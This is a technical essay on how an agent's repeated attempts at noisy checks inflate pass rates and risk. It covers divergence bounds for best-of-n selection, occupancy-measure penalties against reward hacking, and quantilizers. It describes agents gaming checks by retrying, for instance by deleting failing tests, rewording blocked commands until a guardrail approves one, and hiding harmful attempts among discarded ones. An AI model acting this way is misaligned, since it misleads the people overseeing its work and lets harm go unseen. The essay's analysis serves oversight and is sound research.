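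Now suppose the policy may make up to 20 attempts and retries with probability 0.5 after each failure. No successful run includes stopping after a failure, so one exact round of success conditioning produces a policy that always retries. The pass rate rises from 9.5% to 64.2%, although the program is as faulty as before. A policy that already retried with probability 0.99 would change very little, with a chi-squared divergence of about 0.01 at each decision, because it rarely stopped early.

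Russo proves that exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate, but developers decide what counts as success. If they count a pass on a noisy check, the method can raise the pass rate without improving the work. Russo illustrates a related problem with 100 options that give random rewards, where one reliably gives about 0.9 and the other 99 have a mean of 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. Counting only rewards above a fairly high threshold as successes helps to single out the reliable option. If the threshold is too high, the method selects the volatile options instead, because they occasionally produce extreme rewards. Developers who train on an agent's best scores could similarly teach it to choose noisier measurements.

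### Why training masks tool outputs

The text of an agent's run mixes tokens that the model wrote with tokens that tools returned. During training, developers normally mask the tools' tokens, which means excluding them from the calculation. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to use a search engine by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many runs and learns from their rewards. It masked the tokens that came from search results, including in the KL divergence. Its objective gives the trained policy and the reference policy the same search engine, as the cancellation requires.

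*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the theoretical reason for masking tool outputs. Training assigns credit to the policy for the tokens it generated, and the policy did not generate the tool's output. In *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the output still enters the history that the model receives before its next action, but it contributes nothing directly to the update.

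There are also practical reasons for the mask. *Tool-Star* (2025) trained a small model to use several tools, with and without the mask. Without it, the model's reward quickly collapsed to −1. Earlier experiments with a single tool had not shown this collapse, so the damage may depend on the set-up. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns that a model trained without the mask learns to predict the search engine's output as if that output were its own choice. It recommends building the mask during the run and having the software check that the mask is the same length as the token sequence and does not exclude every token.

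Per-action KL would still miss the selection if tool outputs were unmasked. The calculation would then compare two language models' predictions of what the tool will print, which need not match the tool's actual probabilities. For example, if both models gave "pass" a probability of 0.3 when the true figure was 0.05, the comparison would yield zero and still leave out the 1.29 nats.

The training reward matters more. Jin and colleagues told the model that it could search any number of times within a fixed limit on actions, and rewarded only a final answer that matched the known correct one. A lucky search can do little harm there, because the answer it leads to is still checked against an independent standard. If a noisy check replaced the known answer, the same setup would reward the model for rerunning the check.

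### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

One alternative is to compare the states that the two policies reach. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state, or each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a proxy (a stand-in for the true goal) but does worse on the goal itself. In their traffic simulator, for instance, the proxy is average speed and the goal is short journeys. An agent trained on the proxy stops cars on the slip roads so that the motorway runs freely, and the cars waiting to join never complete their journeys.

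Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true gain over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ).

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its reward under the base policy. The weaker the correlation, the more heavily a developer must penalize divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can offer a general guarantee of this kind. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has since extended their framework.

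In a glucose simulator, a policy that gives a patient slightly less insulin at each step resembles the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which bounds the divergence in outcomes by the total divergence over the whole run. An average of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps, enough to allow almost any change in the outcome.

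The experiments compared several penalties in four settings where the two approaches differ. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
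| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The gap is large for glucose and small for traffic. The comparison somewhat favours occupancy because it uses the best of four occupancy penalties but the best of only two action penalties. On traffic, two of the four occupancy penalties did worse than both action penalties, one of them only slightly. Each figure also uses the most successful penalty weight, which a developer would have to guess if they could not observe the true reward. In a fifth setting, a chatbot that gives a single response, the two approaches are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models to use tools over many turns.

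Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, object that often no penalty weight works. The weight must be large enough to make hacking unattractive but small enough to leave real improvement worthwhile, and these requirements can conflict if the best honest policy is also far from the base policy. They tested this in four small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each, by checking whether any weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe base policy and a hacking policy.

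When the policies chose actions with probabilities that rose smoothly with estimated value, a suitable weight existed in all ten runs for one grid world and in no runs for the other three. When the policies mostly took the action with the highest estimated value, a suitable weight existed in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the grid world and the type of divergence. One grid world had no suitable weight under any version.

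This test is demanding because it requires the penalized objective to favour the best policy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues asked only for an improvement on the base policy. Both groups used a tomato-watering world, and their results there are compatible because a penalty can produce a better policy than the base and still rule out the best one. Opryshko and colleagues also scored finished policies rather than training new ones with the penalty. Still, their objection would apply to agents that retry. An agent that has learned to repair its code and rerun the tests reaches states that a weaker base policy seldom reaches, and a penalty on unfamiliar states would discourage those repairs too.

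Neither group tested retries, but the running example shows that an occupancy measure can fail to detect them. Suppose a new task begins as soon as the last one ends, and the only states are "about to run the check", "check failed" and "check passed". Every run of the check still passes with probability 0.05, whatever the policy does afterwards. An agent that makes up to 20 attempts therefore spends 50%, 47.5% and 2.5% of its steps in the three states, and so does a policy that never retries, so the divergence between their state occupancies is zero.

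Including actions in the measure reveals the agent's retries after failures only by comparing its choices with the base policy's, so the divergence is zero again if the base policy also always retries. Including the attempt number in the state makes a greater difference when the base policy retries less. The agent reaches a tenth attempt in 63% of tasks, 512 times as often as a base policy that retries half the time, which does so in 0.12%. The measure could also include the final result as a state that persists long after the task ends. The KL divergence between the agent's occupancy and that of a policy that never retries would then approach 1.29 nats.

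An occupancy measure can count retries if the state description includes either a lasting final result or the number of attempts. The attempt counter must sit outside the sandbox so that a reset does not erase it.

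## What the best-of-n bound says about repeated environment draws

Knowing the number of attempts also lets us bound how far retries can move a result from the one-draw baseline, whatever the base policy does. This bound comes from research on best-of-n and grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. It allows at most about 3 bits of divergence for 20 draws and about 8.5 bits for 1,000.

### Deriving the bound

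Suppose that a tool returns a continuous score, and an agent takes n independent draws and keeps the highest. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw scores at most x, and let f(x) be the corresponding density. The highest score is at most x only if all n scores are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the kept score:

n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x).

Dividing by f(x) gives the density ratio, n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, which is how many times likelier a score of x is after selection than in a single draw. With n = 20, a score that beats 95% of single draws becomes 20 · 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 7.5 times likelier. A score at the very top becomes 20 times likelier, while a median score almost never occurs. Selection makes scores above roughly the 85th percentile likelier and lower scores less likely.

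The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the scores that the agent keeps. Let u = F(x), which is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw from any continuous distribution. Then

D = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ · log u du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the last integral equals −1/n. For n = 20 the divergence is 2.996 − 0.95 = 2.05 nats, or 2.95 bits. The shape of F has dropped out, so the result is the same for running times, simulator rewards and any other continuous score.

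If an agent keeps the best of 20 draws from a tool and someone then runs the tool once more, each of the 21 draws is equally likely to be the highest. The agent's score therefore beats the new one with probability 20/21, or 95.2%. Beirami and colleagues, in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that for the best of n draws this probability is at most n/(n + 1) when ties are possible and count as half a win.

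### Why ties lower the divergence

Beirami and colleagues showed that log n − (n − 1)/n, which several earlier papers treated as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a fair coin on which one side is better. Once the better side has come up, further tosses cannot improve the result. The best of n tosses shows the better side with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

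The noisy check shows where the missing divergence goes. Imagine that the check computes a fine-grained score and passes the program whenever the score is in the top 5%. An agent that sees the scores and keeps the best of 20 reaches the full 2.046 nats, which splits into three parts:

- 1.288 nats from raising the pass rate from 5% to 64.2%
- 0.733 nats from keeping the best failure when all 20 runs fail
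- 0.025 nats from keeping the best pass when several runs pass

An agent that sees only "pass" or "fail" cannot choose among failures or among passes, so only the 1.29 nats from the higher pass rate remain.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the gap between the formula and the true divergence. If no single result has probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 20 draws and no result more likely than 1 in 100,000, the gap is less than 0.01 nats, so the formula is almost exact for finely graded scores. The gap becomes large when the best possible result is common. If that result has probability ε and the agent draws enough times to be nearly sure of getting it, the divergence levels off at log(1/ε) and the gap is about log(nε) − 1.

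In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh gives a different derivation of the bound that explains why it holds for every kind of score. Any score can be written as a non-decreasing function of a random number from one fixed distribution (Mroueh uses the exponential). The best of n scores is then the same function of the highest of n such numbers. The divergence between the distributions of the highest of n numbers and a single number is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. By the data-processing inequality, applying the function cannot increase this divergence. The divergence stays the same if the function is one-to-one, but it can shrink if the function maps many numbers to one score, which produces ties.

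### Rényi bounds and the factor of n

KL divergence averages over all the results an agent keeps, so it can hide a large change in a few of them. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures that can give more weight to such changes. For an order α other than 1,

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log E[ratioᵅ],

where the average is over the one-draw baseline and "ratio" is the density ratio. As α approaches 1, D_α approaches the KL divergence. Larger values of α give more weight to the results whose probability has risen most. For best-of-n with continuous scores, the average of (n uⁿ⁻¹)ᵅ is nᵅ/(α(n − 1) + 1), which leads to the bound that Mroueh proves:

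D_α ≤ (1/(α − 1)) · log( nᵅ / (α(n − 1) + 1) ).

With n = 20, the bound approaches 2.05 nats as α approaches 1, and it is 2.33 nats at α = 2. It approaches log 20, or 3.00 nats, as α goes to infinity.

The order-2 bound can also be written as a limit on the chi-squared divergence, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For 20 draws the limit is 9.26, and the noisy check's divergence is 7.37. Mroueh gives a similar limit on total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. With 20 draws, that change can be at most 81 percentage points, and the check's pass rate rises by 59 points.

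At infinite order, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, so the bound means that n draws can make any result at most n times as likely. This can also be proved directly. The agent can keep a result only if at least one draw produced it, and if a single draw produces it with probability q, the chance that at least one of n does is at most nq. For rare results, the chance is close to nq. Twenty draws, for example, raise the chance of a one-in-10,000 result from 0.01% to 0.1998%.

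### The same bound for tools

The derivation of the best-of-n bound requires only that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. Papers on language models use the reference policy only as a source of such draws. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, consider n independent samples from any distribution on any set, with one chosen by a rule that may depend on the samples in any way. Test verdicts, timings and search results all fit this description, with the one-draw baseline replacing the reference policy.

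The bound also holds for agents that do not choose the highest score. If a single draw lands in some set of results with probability a, at least one of n independent draws lands there with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, and no selection rule can keep a result from the set more often than that. When scores are continuous, best-of-n reaches this maximum for the top-scoring share a, for every a. No other rule can concentrate the results more, so none can have a larger KL divergence. A reviewer who knows that an agent took at most n independent draws can therefore apply the bound without knowing what the agent preferred or when it chose to stop. These exact figures no longer apply if the draws depend on one another, as when a restored simulator repeats the same events.

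An agent that can only redraw a tool's output can do as well as one that sets the tool's odds directly, subject to the same limit on KL divergence. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) compare best-of-n with the distribution that has the highest average score for a given KL divergence. They prove that the two coincide exactly when scores have a ceiling and the shortfall below it follows an exponential distribution.

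### Retrying until success

An agent that retries until it succeeds stops as soon as a result is acceptable. If each draw is acceptable with probability p and there is no limit on attempts, the agent takes 1/p draws on average. Every acceptable result becomes 1/p times likelier, and every other result becomes impossible. The KL divergence is therefore

log(1/p),

which for p = 0.05 is 3.00 nats, or 4.32 bits, the same number that Yudkowsky's measure gives for a pass. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that no procedure that always delivers an acceptable result can have a smaller divergence. An agent that repeats a search until any page supports its claim stays at this minimum. An agent that holds out for the most emphatic supporting page goes beyond it, in effect because it has chosen a stricter standard with a smaller p.

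A reviewer can estimate this divergence without knowing p. If the agent succeeds on attempt M, Beirami and colleagues propose the estimate

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1),

which is 0 for a success on the first attempt and 3.10 nats for a success on the thirteenth. The estimate is correct on average because more than k attempts are needed with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ/k over all k is log(1/p). A single run gives a very noisy estimate, so this is mainly useful for averaging over many tasks.

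With a limit of n attempts, the agent succeeds with probability s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The divergence is then the one between two biased coins, with success probabilities s and p:

D = s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log( (1 − s)/(1 − p) ).

For p = 0.05 and n = 20, this gives a divergence of 1.29 nats, or 1.86 bits. The best-of-20 bound is 2.95 bits, and the ceiling is log 20, or 4.32 bits. The ceiling equals the divergence of unlimited retrying here only because n and 1/p are both 20.

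| Limit on runs (n) | Ceiling, log n (bits) | Best-of-n bound (bits) | Divergence for the noisy check (bits) | Chance of a pass | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 1 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 1.17 | 0.26 | 22.6% | 4.52 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 2.95 | 1.86 | 64.2% | 12.83 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 4.24 | 99.4% | 19.88 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 4.32 | almost 100% | 20.00 |

The bound keeps growing by about one bit for each doubling of n, but the divergence for the check levels off at 4.32 bits. After 100 runs the agent has almost always passed at least once, so raising the limit makes little difference. With a continuous score, the agent could keep improving its result.

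### Average number of draws

A limit of 20 overstates how much an agent selects if it usually stops early. The average number of draws gives a tighter limit on how much more likely any result can become.

Let N be the number of draws the agent takes, and let A be any set of results that a single draw hits with probability q. The agent decides whether to take the k-th draw before seeing it, so the probability that it takes that draw and the draw hits A is P(N ≥ k) · q. Adding this up over all k gives

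E[number of draws that hit A] = q · Σ P(N ≥ k) = q · E[N].

This is a case of Wald's identity: the expected total over a random number of draws equals the expected number of draws times the average of one draw, provided that each decision to stop relies only on what has already happened. The agent can keep a result from A only if at least one draw hit A, and the chance of at least one hit cannot exceed the expected number of hits. Therefore

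P(kept result is in A) ≤ E[N] · q.

No result becomes more than E[N] times as likely as in a single draw, whatever the stopping rule and whichever draw the agent keeps. In the running example, E[N] = (1 − 0.95²⁰)/0.05 = 12.83. The pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.6415, which is also a factor of 12.83. The two are equal because the agent stops at its first pass, so the number of passes is always 0 or 1 and its average is the chance of a pass. An agent that always completed all 20 runs would be just as likely to get at least one pass, but its E[N] would be 20 and the bound would be loose.

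Goc and Flamich (2024) proved this result for data compression in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*. They showed that a program using draws from one distribution to produce a sample from another needs, on average, at least as many draws as the largest density ratio between the two. *Rejection-Sampled Linear Codes for Lossy Compression and Channel Simulation* (2025) restates this as the number of draws growing exponentially with the Rényi divergence of infinite order. Each additional bit of that divergence at least doubles the number of draws required.

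Rejection sampling, a standard method, reaches this minimum. If M is the largest density ratio, the method accepts each draw with probability equal to that draw's density ratio divided by M. As Block and Polyanskiy explain, the overall chance of acceptance is 1/M per draw, so the method takes M draws on average. An agent that can make M draws on average can therefore produce any distribution of results whose density ratio never exceeds M.

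The bound could help a reviewer who has records from many tasks. If an agent averages 1.2 runs of the noisy check on faulty programs, those programs pass at most 6% of the time. But the average has to come from the faulty programs alone. For example, if 90% of an agent's programs are sound and pass on the first run, while the other 10% are faulty and get up to 20 runs each, the overall average is only 2.18 runs. Applying the bound to that average would give a maximum false pass rate of 10.9%, but the true rate is 64.2%.

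A high average number of attempts does not prove that any selection took place. An agent that always runs a tool seven times and keeps the seventh result has E[N] = 7 but keeps an ordinary draw. Goc and Flamich also prove that, for agents that keep their last draw, the KL divergence is at most the entropy of the attempt number, which measures how unpredictable that number is. If the agent always stops at seven, the entropy is zero and so is the divergence. In the running example, the entropy is 2.47 nats, well above the true divergence of 1.29 nats.

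### Small divergence and rare results

In the table above, five runs make a pass 4.5 times as likely, with a KL divergence of only 0.26 bits. The contrast between these two measures can be much greater for rarer results.

Suppose an agent is searching for a result that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw. It takes 10,000 draws, keeps the rare result if it appears, and otherwise keeps the first draw. The agent now returns the rare result about 1% of the time, nearly 10,000 times as often as with a single draw. Yet the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, compared with a best-of-10,000 bound of 8.21, because the agent still returns an ordinary result 99% of the time.

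*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an approximation that explains this. Raising the probability of a result from q to a much larger but still small value a requires a divergence of about a · log(a/q) nats. The ratio a/q affects the divergence only through its logarithm, which is multiplied by the small value a. The next table shows how much a divergence of 0.1 nats can raise the probability of a single result. By the E[N] bound, a/q is also the smallest average number of draws that could produce the increase.

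| Probability under one draw | Highest probability at 0.1 nats | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.3% | 3.5 times |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 37 times |
| 0.0001% | 1.2% | about 12,000 times |

A developer who measured 0.1 nats could therefore have an agent that made a few retries or thousands. The difference matters most for failures too rare to appear in testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a harmful response that one prompt in a hundred million triggers. A test on a million prompts would probably miss it, but it would occur about a hundred times in ten billion uses. If selection made the response a thousand times more likely, the divergence would be tiny, but the number of failures would rise to about 100,000.

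A bound on KL divergence partly limits how likely rare results can become. A lemma in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, shows that raising a result's probability from q to a requires a divergence of more than a · log(1/q) − h(a), where h(a) is the entropy of a coin with bias a and is at most 0.69 nats. Making an extremely improbable result common therefore requires a large divergence. Kwa and colleagues found a string of text that scored highly on a reward model but had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the language model they used. Producing it just 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats. Results with zero probability remain impossible at any finite divergence, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out, so retries can make a lucky pass common only if the check sometimes passes by luck.

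The effect on an average score depends on how likely extreme scores are. If scores follow a normal distribution, a KL divergence of D nats can raise the average by at most √(2D) standard deviations. Mroueh derives this bound for normal and similar distributions. For the best of 20 draws, the limit is 2.02 standard deviations, close to the actual gain of 1.87. If the divergence is very small, the gain must be very small too.

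Kwa and colleagues prove that no such limit exists for heavy-tailed scores, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. The average of such scores can rise by any amount at an arbitrarily small divergence. For example, suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so its average is 2. Raising the chance of a score above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ lifts the average to about 22, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. An agent could hardly achieve this by retrying, however, because making such a score ten million times more likely would require at least ten million draws on average.

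## Correlated, adaptive and nested attempts, and verified limits on risk

The best-of-n formulas treat every attempt as a new, independent draw from one distribution, but real attempts often break that assumption. A transcript may show twenty runs of a check that contain only one real draw, or show only two runs when there were ten more draws.

### Attempts that repeat earlier draws

Suppose the agent in the running example resets its check nineteen times to a snapshot that includes the state of the random number generator, and changes nothing else. All twenty attempts then use the same random draw, so the chance that at least one passes stays at 5%.

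Caching is a milder case. A search tool may store recent results and return them when a query is repeated. If the noisy check returned its last result nine times out of ten and ran afresh otherwise, each retry would turn a failure into a pass with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The probability of at least one pass in twenty attempts would then be 1 − 0.95 · 0.995¹⁹ = 13.6%, slightly less than for three independent runs (14.3%).

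Attempts can also be correlated because they share a cause, such as the machine they run on. Suppose that half of the available machines let the faulty program pass 10% of the time and the other half never do. A single run on a random machine still passes 5% of the time, but twenty runs on one randomly chosen machine produce at least one pass only 43.9% of the time. If the agent gets a new random machine with every reset, that chance rises to 64.2%, the same as for independent runs.

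*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) measured dependence of this kind in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks. For both models tested, successful steps tended to cluster in the same games. Multiplying the steps' average success rates, as if the steps were independent, therefore underestimated the chance of an error-free run.

Dependence between attempts can also help the agent, so assuming independence is not always cautious. If the faulty program passes on exactly one of 20 seeds, a seed chosen at random has a 5% chance of giving a pass, but an agent that tries all 20 is certain to get one.

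### Attempts that change the command

An agent that edits its program after each failure may eventually pass because an edit fixed the program or because a faulty program passed by chance. Suppose each edit repairs a faulty program with probability 0.1, and the check passes sound programs 95% of the time and faulty ones 5% of the time. With up to 20 runs, the agent ends with a pass 95.1% of the time, but 34.7% of those passing programs are still faulty. If each edit works with probability 0.5, 9.5% are faulty.

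The policy makes the edits, which raise the per-action KL if the base policy would have edited less, but the per-action KL does not capture luck from the environment. Counting attempts cannot distinguish repairs from luck, because the same twenty runs may contain mostly one or the other. Running the final version once more helps a great deal, as long as the agent has to keep the result. In the first case, a second pass cuts the faulty share from 34.7% to 2.7%.

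### Loops inside loops

Suppose the agent can run the check up to five times and, if every run fails, start again in a clean sandbox, with at most four starts in all. Each start passes with probability 22.6%, so the chance of a pass within four starts is 1 − (1 − 0.226)⁴ = 64.2%, the same as for 20 runs in a row. But no single log has to record all 20 runs. If the agent passes on the second run of the third start, the outer log records three starts and the latest inner log records two runs, although the agent has run the check twelve times.

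Every further layer multiplies the limit again:

| Layer | Limit in its own log | Total draws allowed | Chance that the faulty program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's inner loop | 5 runs | 5 | 22.6% |
| Starts in a clean sandbox | 4 starts | 20 | 64.2% |
| Test runner that repeats a failed run up to three times | 4 runs | 80 | 98.3% |
| Three agents on the same task | 3 agents | 240 | almost 100% |

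The last row assumes that a coordinating program keeps the first success and drops the rest. The totals also assume fresh draws. If each new start restores the same seed, the agent replays the same five draws and the second row stays at 22.6%.

A reviewer who works out the selection in each log separately can go wrong when combining the figures. Adding works for the ceilings, since log₂ 5 + log₂ 4 = log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, but it understates the best-of-n bound on KL divergence. The bounds for five and four draws are 1.17 and 0.92 bits, which add up to 2.09, while the bound for 20 draws is 2.95.

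Saving progress partway through a task allows far more selection than restarting from the beginning. If the faulty program must pass four independent noisy checks in a row, each with probability 0.05, it passes all four about 6 times in a million. Five complete restarts raise this to about 31 in a million. If the agent instead saves its state after each pass and gets five tries at each check, the chance is 0.226⁴, or about 2,600 in a million. Both plans allow at most 20 runs of a check, but saved states let the agent combine lucky results from different tries, with 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations. The bound based on the average number of draws still holds for each check separately, but the factors multiply across the whole sequence.

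### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Some attempts can do harm as well as produce misleading results, and a developer might want a proven limit on the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes deriving such limits from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

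Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. A level 9 verifier produces a limit that the true probability of failure never exceeds, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to check. They argue that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee, because testers can miss serious failures. They also acknowledge that accurate world models and specifications are hard to build for open-ended settings.

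The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme on these ideas. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on this less likely than before and emphasises verification tools and making society more resilient. For general-purpose agents, verified limits on risk are therefore still mostly a proposal.

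Narrower methods tend to give a figure for a single attempt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an algorithm that searches the possible responses to one prompt and computes a lower limit on the probability of a harmful one. If that limit is 0.0001, a user who submits the prompt 1,000 times has at least a 9.5% chance of getting a harmful response, provided the model draws its responses independently.

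### From one attempt to many

Let Eₜ be the event that attempt t causes harm. The union bound says that

P(at least one of E₁, …, Eₙ) ≤ P(E₁) + … + P(Eₙ),

so if no attempt has a risk above ε, the total risk over n attempts is at most nε. The bound doesn't require independence. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in long conversations, writes each term as an average, over the histories that the model might have reached, of the risk given that history. The bound therefore also covers an agent that plans each attempt in the light of earlier results, provided that the risk stays below ε after every history it can reach.

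With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 attempts, the limit on total risk is 10%. If the attempts are independent and each has risk ε, the total is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%. Adaptive attempts also have a limit of 9.5% if the risk of the next attempt is at most ε after any harmless history, because the chance of avoiding harm throughout is then a product of 1,000 factors of at least 0.9999. The total can reach 10% when ε limits only the average risk of each attempt. For example, suppose one of 10,000 seeds is harmful and an agent tries 1,000 different ones. Each seed has an average risk of 0.0001, but the risk of the next seed rises slightly as the agent rules out harmless ones, and the total is exactly 10%.

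The gap can be much larger if the agent learns something that the certificate did not allow for. Say one of 10,000 user accounts is real and the rest are dummies, so deleting an account at random does harm with probability 0.0001. Once an earlier attempt has listed the accounts, the agent may know which one is real, and its next deletion could do harm with probability 1. A certificate calculated before the listing is no longer valid.

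Risk can also rise because a conversation gets longer. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that return to a task long after the user has set a safety rule for it, such as asking for approval before deleting any email. When the rule appeared only in the earlier conversation, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs after a short conversation and 12.4% after a long one. Their benchmark did not test retries, but failed attempts also lengthen a conversation, so later attempts may well be riskier than the first.

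Shen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the total risk. If the risk at every opportunity is at least ε, given everything that has happened so far, the total risk over n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, even if the attempts aren't independent. An agent that never stops trying will then eventually do harm. It can avoid this only if the risk per attempt shrinks fast enough that the sum over all attempts is finite, and even then some risk remains.

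In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) encountered this accumulation in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too large. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated risk of explosion exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, explosions were frequent even when the guardrail used the true probabilities. If every action carried a risk of exactly 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93%.

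An agent can also use retries to get past the guardrail. In this game it could not propose a blocked action again, which is a sensible rule when there are ten actions. But an agent that writes its own commands can keep rewording a rejected one. If the risk estimate wrongly approved each harmful rewording with an independent probability of 1%, the chance of at least one approval in twenty attempts would be 18.2%. Bengio and colleagues list a related question, how to stop the agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator, as open.

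### Harm in discarded attempts and harm in the kept result

The limit nε covers harm in any attempt, including those the agent discards. A user who looks only at the kept result is concerned instead with the probability of harm in the attempt that produced it. Suppose an agent retries without limit until a check passes, which takes about 20 attempts on average, and each attempt has a 0.0001 chance of causing harm.

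If the harmful action always makes the check pass, as deleting the failing tests might, the agent always keeps the harmful attempt. About 0.2% of kept results are then harmful, twenty times the rate per attempt, and inspecting them would reveal all of the harm. If the harmful action always makes the check fail, as wiping the program's files might, harm still occurs in about 0.2% of tasks, but the agent never keeps a harmful attempt, so inspecting the kept results would reveal none of it.

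In both cases the expected number of harmful attempts is ε times the average number of attempts, and the chance of any harm cannot exceed that number. If an agent may make 1,000 attempts but usually stops after about 20, this limit is far tighter than nε.

A reset helps only with harm that stays inside the sandbox, since it can't undo a sent message or a payment. Shen and colleagues count a task as safely completed only if neither the agent's actions nor the final state breaks the safety rule. An agent that deletes a customer's emails and later restores them still fails. By this standard, every discarded attempt counts unless its effects could not have left the sandbox.

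### Quantilizers and the factor of 1/q

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from a 2016 conference paper, limits selection by design. It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one, and ranks the actions by expected usefulness. It then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.

Each action in the best share becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. So for any cost that is never negative,

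expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives two examples of the limit. Setting q = 0.1 raises the expected cost by a factor of at most 10, and q = 0.01 raises it by a factor of at most 100. The limit holds even if nobody knows the cost in advance, but it is useful only if very costly actions are rare in the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the distribution is based on people. Someone who writes down a goal may forget some possible failures, but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves.

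Best-of-n has the same ceiling, with n in place of 1/q. Best-of-20 and a quantilizer with q = 0.05 can each make a result at most 20 times as likely, so both raise any expected cost by a factor of at most 20. The quantilizer's result is better on average, at the 97.5th percentile of the base distribution compared with the 95.2nd for best-of-20. An agent that reruns the noisy check until it passes, with no limit on attempts, is in effect a quantilizer over results with q = 0.05.

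As MIRI notes, Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With q = 0.05, two decisions can make a particular pair of actions 400 times as likely, and five can make a particular sequence 3.2 million times as likely. The agent that saved its progress after each noisy check had the same advantage. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that the costs of different decisions are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. Leftover changes from earlier attempts could break that assumption, because damage from one attempt may worsen the damage from the next.

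### How repeated passes select for gaps

Averaging several runs reduces noise, but it doesn't fix a check that consistently accepts a certain kind of bad result. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling from language models, noted that software tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can accept wrong programs.

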